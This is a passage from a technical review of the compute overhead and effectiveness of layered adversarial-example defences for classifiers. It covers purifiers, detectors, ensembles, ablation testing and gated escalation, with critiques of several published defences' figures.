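The times for DiffPure differ by a factor of 44, and the H100, the newer GPU, took longer than the A100. The number of steps, the image size, the batch size and the code can all contribute to such a gap. A claimed speedup therefore depends heavily on whose DiffPure it uses as the reference. DBLP is 265 times faster than the 53-second version but only six times faster than the 1.2-second one. (Nguyen and colleagues claim a 47-fold improvement over Lee and Kim's method, but their own times give about 43.)

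Nearly all recent progress comes from taking fewer steps. NADD uses a faster type of diffusion model that needs 29 steps. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) applies a filter that needs negligible compute, then uses super-resolution, which takes tens of steps, instead of image generation. The largest reduction comes from distillation, which trains a new model to jump almost directly to the end of the process. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), the source of OSCP, builds on distilled models that generate an image in two to four steps.

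Distillation moves some of the compute into training. *DBLP* trains for 20,000 iterations on batches of four images and generates a 100-step PGD attack during training. If every image gets a fresh attack, that is about 8 million attack steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. The defender does this training once, although adapting the purifier to a new classifier might mean repeating it.

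Using fewer steps can also reduce protection. *VideoPure* (2025) compares two versions of DiffPure in tests on video with an RTX 3090. The faster version cut the time from 37.8 to 3.0 seconds, but the average defence score fell from 70.6 to 49.8 per cent. VideoPure's own method took 8.5 seconds and scored 82.3 per cent.

### Detectors

A detector that reads the classifier's own activations does very little arithmetic. If it feeds the 2,048 values that a ResNet-50 produces just before its final layer to 64 hidden units, that takes about 131,000 multiplications, compared with about 4 billion for the ResNet-50. In practice, reading out the activations and starting another small program takes longer than the arithmetic, so 0.05 passes is a cautious allowance for the detector.

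A detector with its own network adds compute equal to one full classifier pass if the two networks are the same size. More generally, the number of passes it adds is the detector's compute divided by the classifier's. The detector can run before the classifier or in parallel with it, and running in parallel need not add latency if there is a free GPU.

The compute a detector adds depends on how many times it calls a model and how large that model is. Some detectors have no network of their own but still add a lot of compute because they rerun the classifier. The rounding detector that Meskini and colleagues tested needs one extra run. A detector that estimates uncertainty by running the classifier 50 times with random units switched off would add 50.

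### When costs add and when they multiply

When each layer of a hybrid defence runs once, in sequence or in parallel, the total compute is the sum of the layers' compute. Wang and colleagues' defence takes 0.04 seconds to prepare a CIFAR-10 image before any attacker can get hold of it. DiffPure takes another 0.3 seconds when the image arrives, so the combination takes 0.34 seconds. On ImageNet, the two steps take 1.3 and 1.2 seconds, for a total of 2.5 seconds.

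Compute multiplies when one defence runs inside the loop of another. Smoothing an ensemble of three models with 100 noisy copies takes 300 passes, since every copy goes through every model. Purifying each copy first would also multiply the purifier's compute by 100. The same happens in training. Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 11 passes per update, so training three models this way takes 33 times the compute of training one model normally. If the attack also has to pass through an autoencoder that takes half a pass and trains along with the classifier, each of the 11 passes becomes 1.5, and a single model takes 16.5 times the normal compute.

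A typical inference budget covers three models that need equal compute, an autoencoder that needs half as much as one model, and a detector that reads existing activations. The autoencoder processes the image once, and all three models classify the result.

| Layer | Baseline passes |
|---|---|
| Three models | 3.00 |
| Autoencoder | 0.50 |
| Detector on existing activations | 0.05 |
| Total | 3.55 |

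This total depends on which images the models process, even when the components stay the same. At 3.55x, the models see only the purified image, so the detector reads activations from which the autoencoder may already have removed the signs of an attack. If the detector is to examine the original image, one of the models has to run on that too, which brings the total to 4.55x. Some designs compare the votes of all three models before and after purification, because a large change suggests an attack. That adds three passes to the original 3.55x, for a total of 6.55x.

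### Which combinations stay between two and five times

The next table applies these counts to several always-on hybrids and, for comparison, to smoothing and a large ensemble, each used alone. Its figures hold if separate networks train on the same data for equally long, and they exclude the small amount of compute needed to train a detector on existing activations.

| Defence | Inference | Training |
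|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier, detector on its activations | 1.05x | 11x |
| Adversarially trained classifier, separate detector of equal size | 2x | 12x |
| Three models, autoencoder, detector on activations | 3.55x | 3.5x |
| The same with adversarially trained models | 3.55x | 33.5x |
| The same with votes before and after purification | 6.55x | 33.5x |
| Adversarially trained 10 ms classifier, 0.2 s diffusion purifier | 21x | 11x plus the purifier |
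| ATHENA's 22 weak defences | at least 22x | 22x |
| Smoothing, label only, 50 copies | 50x | about 1x |
| Smoothing with certificate, 2,000 copies | 2,000x | about 1x |

Wen and colleagues' range of two to five times for hybrids fits the compute needed at inference for small ensembles with a light autoencoder and a detector, or for one robust classifier with a second network of similar size. It also fits training with single-step attacks, or with ten-step attacks on a minority of the images. Ten-step adversarial training on the whole data set exceeds the range even without counting the other layers.

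At inference, smoothing and diffusion purification use compute so far above the range that trimming the other defence layers would barely change the total. A hybrid with a 2,000-pass certificate could stay under 5x only if it certified fewer than one input in 500.

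## Checking that each layer earns its cost

Removing a layer saves all of its compute, whereas a schedule only makes it run less often, so anyone planning a schedule should first find out which layers the system needs. The usual method is ablation, taking out one layer and measuring how well the rest performs. For an adversarial defence, the attack also has to be adapted to the remaining layers.

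### How to remove a layer

Start with the complete hybrid. Measure its robust accuracy (the share of adversarial inputs that it handles correctly), its accuracy on clean inputs and its overhead ratios. Then take out one layer, build a new adaptive attack against what remains, and measure everything again. The layer's return on inference compute is

return = (R_full − R_without) ÷ (C_full − C_without)

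where R is robust accuracy in percentage points and C is compute in baseline passes. Training compute needs a separate calculation, in GPU-hours.

The table applies this to invented accuracy figures for the earlier 3.55x hybrid (three adversarially trained models, an autoencoder and a detector). A flag counts as correct on an adversarial input and as an error on a clean one.

| Version | Inference | Robust accuracy | Points lost | Points per pass |
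|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hybrid | 3.55x | 58.0% | – | – |
| No detector | 3.50x | 57.0% | 1.0 | 20 |
| No autoencoder | 3.05x | 58.5% | −0.5 | −1 |
| One model instead of three | 1.55x | 54.0% | 4.0 | 2 |

Here the autoencoder uses half a pass and adds nothing. The detector's gain per pass looks large mainly because the detector uses so little compute. Its one-point gain is only ten images in a test of 1,000. If the hybrids with and without the detector differ on 40 images and the full hybrid is right on 25 of them, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15 per cent of the time, so the detector needs a larger test. Whether two extra models are worth using for a four-point gain depends on what else the same two passes could be used for, such as running one larger model.

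Two layers that stop the same attacks can each seem useless when tested by removal, because the other layer still stops those attacks. It is therefore safer to remove only the layer with the lowest return and then test the remaining ones again. With four layers, this takes at most 11 versions, including the full hybrid and the undefended model. Because a gate is meant to save compute, its test should instead measure how much compute the later layers would use without it.

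### Why protection doesn't add up

If three detectors each missed 20 per cent of attacks, and missed them independently, only 0.8 per cent would get past all three. But an attacker who knows about the detectors can look for inputs that all of them miss. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested how much harder this is than fooling a single detector.

"Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong" tests three combined defences against an attacker who knows fully how each one works. The first, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if the answers differ too much. The second, specialists+1, combines a general classifier with specialists that each handle some of the classes. The third combines three detectors from different research groups and rejects an image if any of them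 flags it.

For each defence, He and colleagues took 100 random test images, kept those the model classified correctly, and searched for the smallest alteration that would defeat the defence. They measured its size as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Every combined defence failed on every image. The table gives the average size of the alterations.

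| Defence | Data | Undefended | Colour reduction alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

Combining defences made some attacks harder, but not by much for the compute involved. Colour reduction alone needs one classifier pass, while the combined squeezing detector needs three. On MNIST, the attacker had to make a 23 per cent larger alteration with the two extra passes. Specialists+1 needs up to 21 networks for ten classes and raised the required alteration by 81 per cent. He and colleagues still judged all these alterations small.

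On CIFAR-10, the combined squeezing detector was easier to fool than colour reduction alone. This is suspicious, because an image that gets past the combined detector should usually fool colour reduction as well. The attack on colour reduction was probably not the best possible one. Rounding the colours removes the gradients that guide the search, so He and colleagues relied on the search happening to find images that still worked after rounding.

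Their test of the three detectors also suggests a quick way to find a redundant layer. They made adversarial images against one detector at a time and checked how often these also fooled the other two. The third detector looks for unusual activations in the last hidden layer. Images made against either of the first two fooled it 92 to 96 per cent of the time, while images made against it fooled the others only about a fifth of the time. The third detector therefore added little to the other two and would be the first to consider removing.

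Later work mostly supports the warning about shared weaknesses. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) notes that advanced transferable attacks can deceive several members of an ensemble at once. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) finds mixed evidence from intrusion detection, where results depend on the ensemble's diversity, the choice of models, the type of attack and the test procedure. For language models, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests each safeguard with a search that targets the quantity it computes. The paper also identifies the one defence for which an adaptive attack exceeded the research budget, and this kind of disclosure is worth copying in any ablation.

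### Up to 518 times the inference time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) measured both compute, which He and colleagues didn't measure, and robustness for nine published defences that adjust the input or the model during inference. For each defence, Croce and colleagues built the strongest attack they could and compared the classifier's robustness with and without the defence.

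All figures are for CIFAR-10. The permitted change per pixel value was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255.

| Defence | Inference time | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2x | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD+ | 4x | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary | 8x | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-purifier | 40x | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
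| HD | 46x | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | 59x | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 176x | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Contrastive reversal | 407x | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518x | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

None of the five defences built on an already robust classifier improved it, and four made it worse. The other four defences started from classifiers with little or no robustness and added some. ADP, which purifies the image with a generative model, added 33.7 points, by far the largest gain. However, SODEF's underlying classifier reached 53.9 per cent through adversarial training alone, with no extra inference time. A layer can therefore pass the removal test and still be a poor use of compute, because another method could provide more protection.

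The choice of attack can reverse the result of an ablation, as it did for the AID-purifier. When Croce and colleagues made adversarial images against the bare classifier and then ran them through the purifier, robust accuracy seemed to rise from 49.3 to 56.0 per cent. When they attacked the purifier and classifier together, it fell to 43.8 per cent. The first test measures robustness only against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier.

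The Anti-adversary defence changes the image to increase the classifier's confidence in the label it has already chosen. Apart from rare rounding errors, this can't turn a wrong answer into a right one. It can only disrupt attacks that rely on confidence scores. Croce and colleagues measured the same accuracy, 66.6 per cent, with and without the defence when they used RayS, an attack that needs only the final label.

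They had to rebuild HD from its description, and they ran contrastive reversal on batches of 50 images instead of the original 512, which may have weakened it. They also don't rule out better defences of this kind in future. The results are strong evidence against these nine defences as published, and a good reason to test any newer purifier in the same way.

### Combinations that help

One argument for combining defences is that the best defence varies with the attack, so Meng and colleagues expected many diverse weak defences to complement one another. This suggests gains against a mixture of existing attacks, but those gains may not hold against an attacker who optimises against all the defences at once.

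*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* suggests another approach, training every member of an ensemble adversarially so that the vote no longer depends on weak models. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) reports that its method, which treats images before an attacker can alter them, further improved four adversarially trained systems. The paper's related tests use attacks built on substitute models, so the gain against an attacker with full knowledge could be smaller.

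Defences can also undermine one another. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a method called Def\Con that predicts such conflicts without running an experiment. It covers defences against different risks, including evasion, poisoning, model theft, privacy leaks and unfair treatment of groups. For two defences applied in a given order, it works as follows:

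1. Check whether both act at the same stage: before, during or after training.
2. If they do, predict a conflict when the later one changes the whole model or all the training data, since this can overwrite the earlier one. Otherwise, predict that they are compatible.
3. If they act at different stages, check whether the earlier defence makes use of a weakness. If it doesn't, predict that they are compatible.
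4. If it does, predict a conflict when the later defence removes that weakness.

For instance, a watermark for proving ownership of a model may rely on a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a chosen answer. Adversarial training suppresses backdoors, so Def\Con predicts that the two defences conflict, as earlier experiments had found.

Duddu and colleagues first compared Def\Con's predictions with the results of eight combinations from earlier studies. Def\Con got seven right, while a simpler rule that accepts any two defences at different stages got four. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, was 90 per cent for Def\Con and 40 per cent for the simpler rule. They then tested 30 new combinations on two sets of small images. Def\Con scored 86 per cent on these in the version published in 2025 (81 per cent in the first preprint), and the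 simpler rule scored 36 per cent. The 86 per cent is the better guide to Def\Con's accuracy, because they had used earlier studies to develop the method.

Def\Con takes almost no compute, which makes it useful when a robust model also needs a watermark or privacy protection, but it can't replace an ablation of a hybrid evasion defence. Duddu and colleagues left out pairs of defences with the same objective. They also excluded input processing, which includes purifiers and input detectors, because they considered it not robust. Adversarial training was the only evasion defence in their experiments. By the steps above, an adversarially trained classifier followed by a purifier would count as compatible, yet such a classifier scored 5.5 points lower with the AID-purifier.

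### A four-part defence for intrusion detection

Le, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness Network Intrusion Detection Based on Multi-Model Ensemble Approach*, tested a hybrid with four parts: a median filter on the input, an ensemble of five models, adversarial training and an anomaly detector. They applied it to two types of model that combine many decision trees (XGBoost and LightGBM) and two types of neural network (TabNet and the residual MLP). They used two network traffic datasets, one from connected devices (RT_IOT2022) and one from web applications (Web_IDS23).

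| Data | Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT_IOT2022 | XGBoost | 99.5 → 77.5% | 56.2 → 77.1% |
| RT_IOT2022 | LightGBM | 99.5 → 77.7% | 45.1 → 77.0% |
| RT_IOT2022 | Residual MLP | 98.7 → 98.0% | 94.4 → 97.0% |
| RT_IOT2022 | TabNet | 97.9 → 76.7% | 91.1 → 76.5% |
| Web_IDS23 | XGBoost | 98.3 → 55.9% | 41.1 → 54.5% |
| Web_IDS23 | LightGBM | 44.7 → 55.3% | 18.7 → 51.9% |
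| Web_IDS23 | Residual MLP | 97.8 → 96.3% | 76.0 → 86.1% |
| Web_IDS23 | TabNet | 88.7 → 54.2% | 48.3 → 53.1% |

Only the residual MLP gained robustness on both data sets with little loss of clean accuracy. On RT_IOT2022, the defence lowered TabNet's accuracy on both clean and attacked traffic. It still scored 96 per cent on a common measure, the reduction in the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, because both fell to about the same level. Several traffic classes in RT_IOT2022 also dropped to an F1 score near zero with the defended tree models and TabNet, which was not visible in the averages.

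Most of the extra compute went into training. On Web_IDS23, the defended TabNet took 10,941 seconds to train (about three hours), the residual MLP 4,830 and XGBoost 3,621. Le and colleagues put the added inference time at roughly 0.05 to 0.15 seconds and call it modest, which is fair only if the figure covers a whole batch rather than a single connection.

The ablation study tested each part of the defence alone, and the simpler system often did better. On Web_IDS23, XGBoost with adversarial training alone reached about 92 per cent accuracy under attack and kept nearly all its clean accuracy, while the full defence reached about 54 per cent under attack. LightGBM did better with the ensemble alone, and TabNet with adversarial training alone.

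The median filter probably caused most of the damage. It replaces each value with the median of that value and its neighbours, which makes sense for pixels but not for a table whose neighbouring columns may hold unrelated measurements. When Le and colleagues varied the filter's width, clean accuracy on RT_IOT2022 was about 99 per cent at the width that leaves the data unchanged and about 78 per cent at larger widths. Using the width that leaves the data unchanged amounts to removing the filter, so this comparison is closer to the removal procedure than the official ablation is.

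The anomaly detector could not have improved accuracy in this design. When it flags an input, the system mixes the ensemble's probabilities (weighted 60%) with an equal probability for every class (40%). This lowers confidence but doesn't change which class ranks first. The detector may be useful if low-confidence inputs go to a person or another defence, but it isn't needed to choose the label.

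The case for the simpler systems is weaker than the gap between 92 and 54 per cent suggests. Those figures are averages over six standard attacks, four of which add random noise or blank out and swap values at random. The adaptive attacks targeted only XGBoost and the residual MLP, each undefended and with the full defence. They reduced the full defence's accuracy only slightly, but XGBoost with adversarial training alone would need the same test before anyone relied on its 92 per cent.

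### When to keep a layer

A layer is worth keeping if removing it lowers robust accuracy by more than the test's margin of error, no other use of the same compute would protect the system better, and the loss of clean accuracy is acceptable. The test needs a new adaptive attack for each version of the defence, with and without the layer. A layer that fails any of these conditions should be removed, and the remaining layers should be tested again. A detector that adds 0.05 passes needs less evidence than a purifier that adds 100, but low compute alone doesn't justify keeping a layer. The median filter used very little compute and probably accounted for a loss of about 20 points of clean accuracy.

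The rule works only if the attacks are strong enough. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats a widely used checklist, which calls for adaptive attacks, several different kinds of attack and a check that each has converged. Several results should make a reader doubt an ablation:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM does better than a multi-step one. Croce and colleagues noticed this in the original tests of self-supervised purification, whose robust accuracy later fell from 51.0 to 3.7 per cent.
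- An attack designed for the defence does worse than one that ignores it. The designer of an adaptive attack can always fall back on the simpler attack, so this means that the adaptive version is badly built.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or restarts. On house-number images, the AID-purifier dropped from 29.1 to 25.0 per cent when Croce and colleagues gave the attack more steps and restarts.
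- Every version of the system faces the same saved set of adversarial inputs.
- The attack program returns the original image whenever it fails. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, does this by default, so many of the "adversarial" images in a transfer test may be clean. With these images SODEF scored 60.9 per cent, and with properly altered ones 52.2 per cent.
- The test uses only one size of alteration. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such a test can mistake a failed attack for a robust model.

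An attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is by exceeding the permitted perturbation size. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that one attack reduced a defence to near-zero robustness with alterations up to 20 times the permitted size. When the limit was enforced, the defence was considerably more robust, though it still had some weaknesses. Checking the largest pixel change in the saved adversarial images takes a few lines of code and can keep a team from dropping a layer that works.

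## Running the expensive layers only on suspicious inputs

A layer that passes the removal test doesn't have to run on every input. Most systems receive far more clean inputs than adversarial ones, so a gate that recognises the clean ones can let them skip the compute-heavy layers. The compute saved depends on how much the gate itself uses and how often it mistakenly sends clean inputs to those layers.

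### The cost of a gated defence

Every input goes through the undefended model, which takes one baseline pass, and through the gate, which takes g passes. A share q of the inputs, the escalation rate, goes on to the expensive layer, which takes another d passes. The average gives

overhead ratio = 1 + g + q·d

Both adversarial and clean inputs contribute to the escalation rate. If a share p of all inputs is adversarial and the gate detects a share t of those, they add p·t. The gate also wrongly flags a share f of the clean inputs, so

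q = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Suppose the gate takes a tenth of a pass and the expensive layer takes four. One input in 1,000 is adversarial, the detection rate is 95 per cent and the false positive rate is 5 per cent. Then

q = 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.0509

overhead ratio = 1 + 0.1 + 0.0509 × 4 ≈ 1.30x

Without a gate, the expensive layer would run on every input, and total compute would be 1 + 4 = 5x. Gating removes about 92 per cent of the extra compute.

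About 98 per cent of the escalated inputs in this example are clean. When attacks are rare, the compute that escalation uses depends almost entirely on the false positive rate and very little on the detection rate. The next table varies the false positive rate and the expensive layer, with the other figures unchanged.

| Expensive layer | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 passes | 1.14x | 1.30x | 1.50x |
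| 20 passes, such as a fast diffusion purifier | 1.32x | 2.12x | 3.12x |
| 2,000 passes, such as a smoothing certificate | 23x | 103x | 203x |

A gate with a 5 per cent false positive rate reduces the compute for a 20-pass purifier to about 2x. Keeping the 2,000-pass certificate under 5x would require a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent.

Gating takes less compute than an always-on layer as long as g is smaller than (1 − q)·d. If the gate takes 0.1 passes and the layer takes four, gating saves compute until 97.5 per cent of inputs escalate. If the gate takes three passes, gating saves compute only when fewer than 25 per cent escalate. The overhead ratio can't fall below 1 + g, even if nothing escalates.

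The calculation changes slightly for purifiers, because a gated purifier usually needs a second classifier run on each cleaned input, which d must include. An always-on purifier runs the classifier only once. If purifying takes three passes, d is four, but the always-on system takes 4x the compute of the classifier alone instead of 5x.

The formula gives an average, so it doesn't describe the slowest inputs. In the example, an escalated input takes 5.1 passes, slightly more than in the always-on system. The average also assumes that the share of attacks stays steady, but an attacker can raise it by sending more suspicious inputs.

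### What gets past the gate

The expensive layer can't stop an attack that never reaches it. If it detects a share r of the attacks it receives, then

overall detection rate = t·r

If a gate detects 95 per cent of attacks and the expensive layer detects 98 per cent of those passed to it, together they detect 93.1 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, the gate has to detect at least 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 97 per cent. Improving only the expensive layer would reach that target only if it detected every attack it received.

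The value of r has to be measured on attacks that the gate has flagged. Those may be the more obvious attacks, in which case the layer will do better on them than on attacks in general, or they may be ones that the layer handles poorly. Testing each layer separately can't determine which is the case.

False positive rates multiply in the same way if the system acts only when both layers flag an input. If the expensive layer wrongly flags 2 per cent of the clean inputs it receives, the overall false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent. About one in 54 of the inputs that the gate flags is adversarial, compared with nearly half of those that both layers flag.

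*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, derives the same products and states the assumption behind them. Each stage's own rates can be multiplied only if the stages make mistakes independently, both on attacks and on harmless inputs. A second stage that repeats the gate's mistakes removes few false alarms. The paper's example is two stages using the same language model with different prompts, which add delay but little new information.

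The gate also changes which clean inputs the expensive layer receives. *CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a system that detects radio jamming in factory networks. The second stage was trained on all kinds of clean signal, but in use it would receive only the unusual ones that the gate had flagged, which raised its false alarm rate. Bouferroum and colleagues therefore trained part of it further on clean signals that had passed through the gate, mixed with some of the original data. In the final system, the gate flagged 8.6 per cent of clean signals and the second stage cleared about 95 per cent of those, leaving an overall false positive rate of 0.4 per cent.

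### Choosing the threshold

Most gates compute a score for each input and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more attacks but also sends more clean inputs to the expensive layers. The compute budget limits how many false positives the gate can produce, and the detection target determines the minimum share of attacks it must flag.

With a budget of 1.5x and the same gate and expensive layer as before, the escalation rate can be at most (1.5 − 1.1) ÷ 4, or 10 per cent, which allows a false positive rate of just under 10 per cent. For the system to detect 95 per cent of attacks overall, the gate must detect about 97 per cent of them. If no threshold meets both limits, the system needs a better gate, an expensive layer that uses less compute, or a different target.

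The next table illustrates the choice with invented scores. Scores for clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for adversarial inputs follow the same distribution, but with mean 3.29.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Gate's detection rate | Overall detection rate | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 83% | 82% | 1.14x |
| 1.64 | 5% | 95% | 93.1% | 1.30x |
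| 1.41 | 8% | 97% | 95.1% | 1.42x |
| 1.28 | 10% | 98% | 95.8% | 1.50x |

Going from 93.1 to 95.1 per cent adds only 0.12 passes per input, whereas it would add about 0.6 with a 20-pass layer. The gate can therefore send inputs to the expensive layer more freely when that layer uses less compute.

A team can set the threshold without any adversarial inputs. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes this approach in a detector for attacks on voice recognition. The researchers chose a target false positive rate, found the corresponding threshold on clean recordings and then applied it to attacked ones. This fixes the running cost without assuming any particular attack, but the detection rate still needs to be tested against attacks, including ones designed to stay below the threshold.

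Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, set the threshold at the mean score of clean inputs plus γ standard deviations. They tuned γ between 0.5 and 3.0, along with their other settings, to minimise the sum of the error rates on clean and attacked recordings. The best value varied with the attack, but a defender doesn't know which attack will come, so they chose one configuration for each protected model based on the average over three attacks.

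A threshold expressed in standard deviations has a known false positive rate only if the shape of the distribution is known. For normally distributed scores, 1.64 standard deviations above the mean gives 5 per cent, but for other distributions the rate can be as high as 27 per cent. A safer threshold is the value that 5 per cent of the clean scores exceed.

Estimating the false positive rate precisely requires a large sample of clean inputs. At a rate of 1 per cent, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten flagged inputs, which is too few for a precise estimate. With 10,000, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points. The sample should come from the traffic the system will handle, and the team should keep monitoring the escalation rate afterwards. If ordinary inputs change and the false positive rate doubles from 5 to 10 per cent, the overhead in the example rises from 1.30x to 1.50x,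 even with no additional attacks.

### How much compute a gate needs

The gate in CITADEL is a network with 1,362 parameters that runs on the sensor's own microcontroller. The second stage has about 2.8 million parameters and runs on a small GPU. Bouferroum and colleagues trained the gate to treat a missed attack as twice as serious as a false alarm, and set its threshold so that fewer than 10 per cent of clean signals went to the second stage. The gate still sent on every signal from the known types of jamming. When they bypassed it and sent everything to the second stage, detection of new types of jamming changed by less than 0.1 points.

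Jamming may be an easy case for a small gate, though, because it necessarily adds energy to the radio signal. An adversarial image can look identical to a clean one. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) use the protected model itself to detect adversarial images. Their detector checks for unusually large changes between a few consecutive layers and for unstable output when the input changes slightly. It needs only clean data for fitting and calibration, and they report much lower overhead than for detectors that use a separate encoder or search a reference set. Checking the stability of the output probably still takes at least one extra run of part of the model.

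Kayhan and Yan's gate, which protects models that distinguish real from synthetic speech, needs much more compute. A diffusion model lightly purifies every recording, and the protected model scores both the original and the purified copy. If the score drops by more than a set threshold, the recording goes through a much stronger purification. The gate flagged over 90 per cent of adversarial recordings, but even a clean recording needs one light purification and two runs of the protected model.

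Suppose light purification takes 40 diffusion steps, strong purification takes 200, and 5 per cent of recordings need the strong pass after the light one. The average is 40 + 0.05 × 200 = 50 steps per recording, a quarter of what strong purification of every recording would take. But purification applied to every recording works best at a lower strength. If that took 100 steps, running the strong pass selectively would save only half the steps.

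The better argument for this gate is accuracy. Kayhan and Yan measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system rejects real speech as often as it accepts fake speech. On clean recordings, the gated defence stayed within one percentage point of the undefended models. Applying the strong purification to every recording made the results worse, even on attacked recordings, for all nine combinations of model and attack. The gate allows the use of a treatment that would do too much damage if it ran on every input, which could justify the gate even if it saved no compute.

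### TRO+CABDR and the ten-pass gate

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, built a gated defence for a neural network that classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless. The network works from 2,381 features of each file. Trust-raw override (TRO) handles a batch of files as follows:

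1. The classifier makes a prediction for every file.
2. It then runs ten more times on every file with a random selection of its units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The variance of the ten answers measures its uncertainty.
3. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system extracts raw features from the file, such as how often each byte value occurs. A second classifier makes a prediction from these features. A cache stores recent results so that the system doesn't have to repeat the work.
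4. The final answer is a weighted average of the two predictions, with more weight on the raw features when uncertainty is high.

Confidence-adaptive bit-depth reduction (CABDR) uses the same uncertainty to decide how coarsely to round the classifier's input. It keeps 8 bits when uncertainty is low and drops to 6 or 4 as uncertainty rises. The system also adjusts its thresholds while it runs.

Average attack success fell from 72.3 to 34.4 per cent, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.4 to 91.0 per cent. Throughput fell from 20,475 to 11,638 files per second, an overhead ratio of 1.76x. These would be good results for a gated defence, but the rest of the paper raises doubts about the compute figures.

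The most obvious problem is the gate, whose ten dropout passes run on every file. The defence therefore needs at least 11x as many passes as the baseline, even if no file escalates. The measured overhead is only 1.76x because the network is small. It needs about 3 million multiplications per file, which an H100 GPU can do in far less time than the baseline takes per file. Most of the baseline time probably goes on moving data and starting work on the GPU, so extra passes add little. Doubling the dropout passes to twenty raised the overhead only to 2.31x. On a processor with no idle capacity, the ratio could be much closer to 11x.

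How much compute the gate saves is also unclear. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi don't report the escalation rate, so nobody can separate the gate's share of the overhead from that of the raw-feature analysis. They ran their throughput tests on features extracted in advance. In a live system, extracting raw features from files may take the most compute, and the gate is meant to limit how often that happens. The complete defence processed 11,638 files per second, while their headline figure of 1.26 million covers inference alone, in larger batches.

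The comparison with adversarial training has a different error. The results table lists an adversarially trained classifier at 2,047 files per second, or 10x, but the ratio should be about 1x because the architecture is unchanged. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi write that adversarial training takes 8 to 12 times as long as standard training, so a training figure has probably ended up in an inference column. With the ratio corrected, adversarial training would use less compute at inference and have the lower attack success rate, 28.6 per cent, but it would take much longer to train.

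The claimed saving of $401,000 a year depends on the same 10x and on a baseline cost of $133 per million files. That $133 is the price of renting the GPU for a full day at $5.56 an hour, but at 20,475 files per second, a million files take 49 seconds and cost about 8 cents.

The paper ranks the versions of the defence by an efficiency score, defined as (1 − attack success rate) ÷ overhead ratio. The last column of the table shows this score, recalculated from the other figures.

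| Version | Attack success rate | Overhead ratio | Published score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 72.3% | 1.00x | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| TRO only | 42.1% | 1.40x | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| CABDR only | 44.5% | 1.30x | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Both, fixed thresholds | 38.8% | 1.85x | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Full system | 34.4% | 1.76x | 0.82 | 0.37 |

According to a note, the published scores are normalised to a range from 0 to 1. But rescaling can't change their order, and by the stated formula the full system ranks below either component alone. The overheads are also odd. TRO and CABDR use the same uncertainty estimate, so their combined overhead should be less than the 1.70x you get by adding their separate overheads, but the measured figure is 1.76x.

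The fall in attack success may still be real, but the attack adapted to the defence succeeded less often (31.5 per cent) than the standard C&W attack (37.2 per cent), which suggests that the adaptation was weak. A team that needs the lowest attack success rate might still choose the full system over CABDR alone. A gate that uses the confidence from the classifier's existing pass would be worth trying first, since it would add almost no compute.

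### AMDS and the late exit

In *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), a defence for network intrusion detection, the gate itself uses few operations but comes too late. The system has six classifiers: a decision tree, a random forest, two models based on boosted trees, a logistic regression and a small neural network. An input can leave the cascade at three points:

- After all six models have voted, if their combined confidence is above 0.85 and their disagreement is below 0.15.
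- After a suspicion score that combines uncertainty, disagreement and Mahalanobis distance. This measures how far an input lies from normal traffic, taking into account how the features vary together.
- After a final stage that gives more weight to the models that do best against the suspected type of attack.

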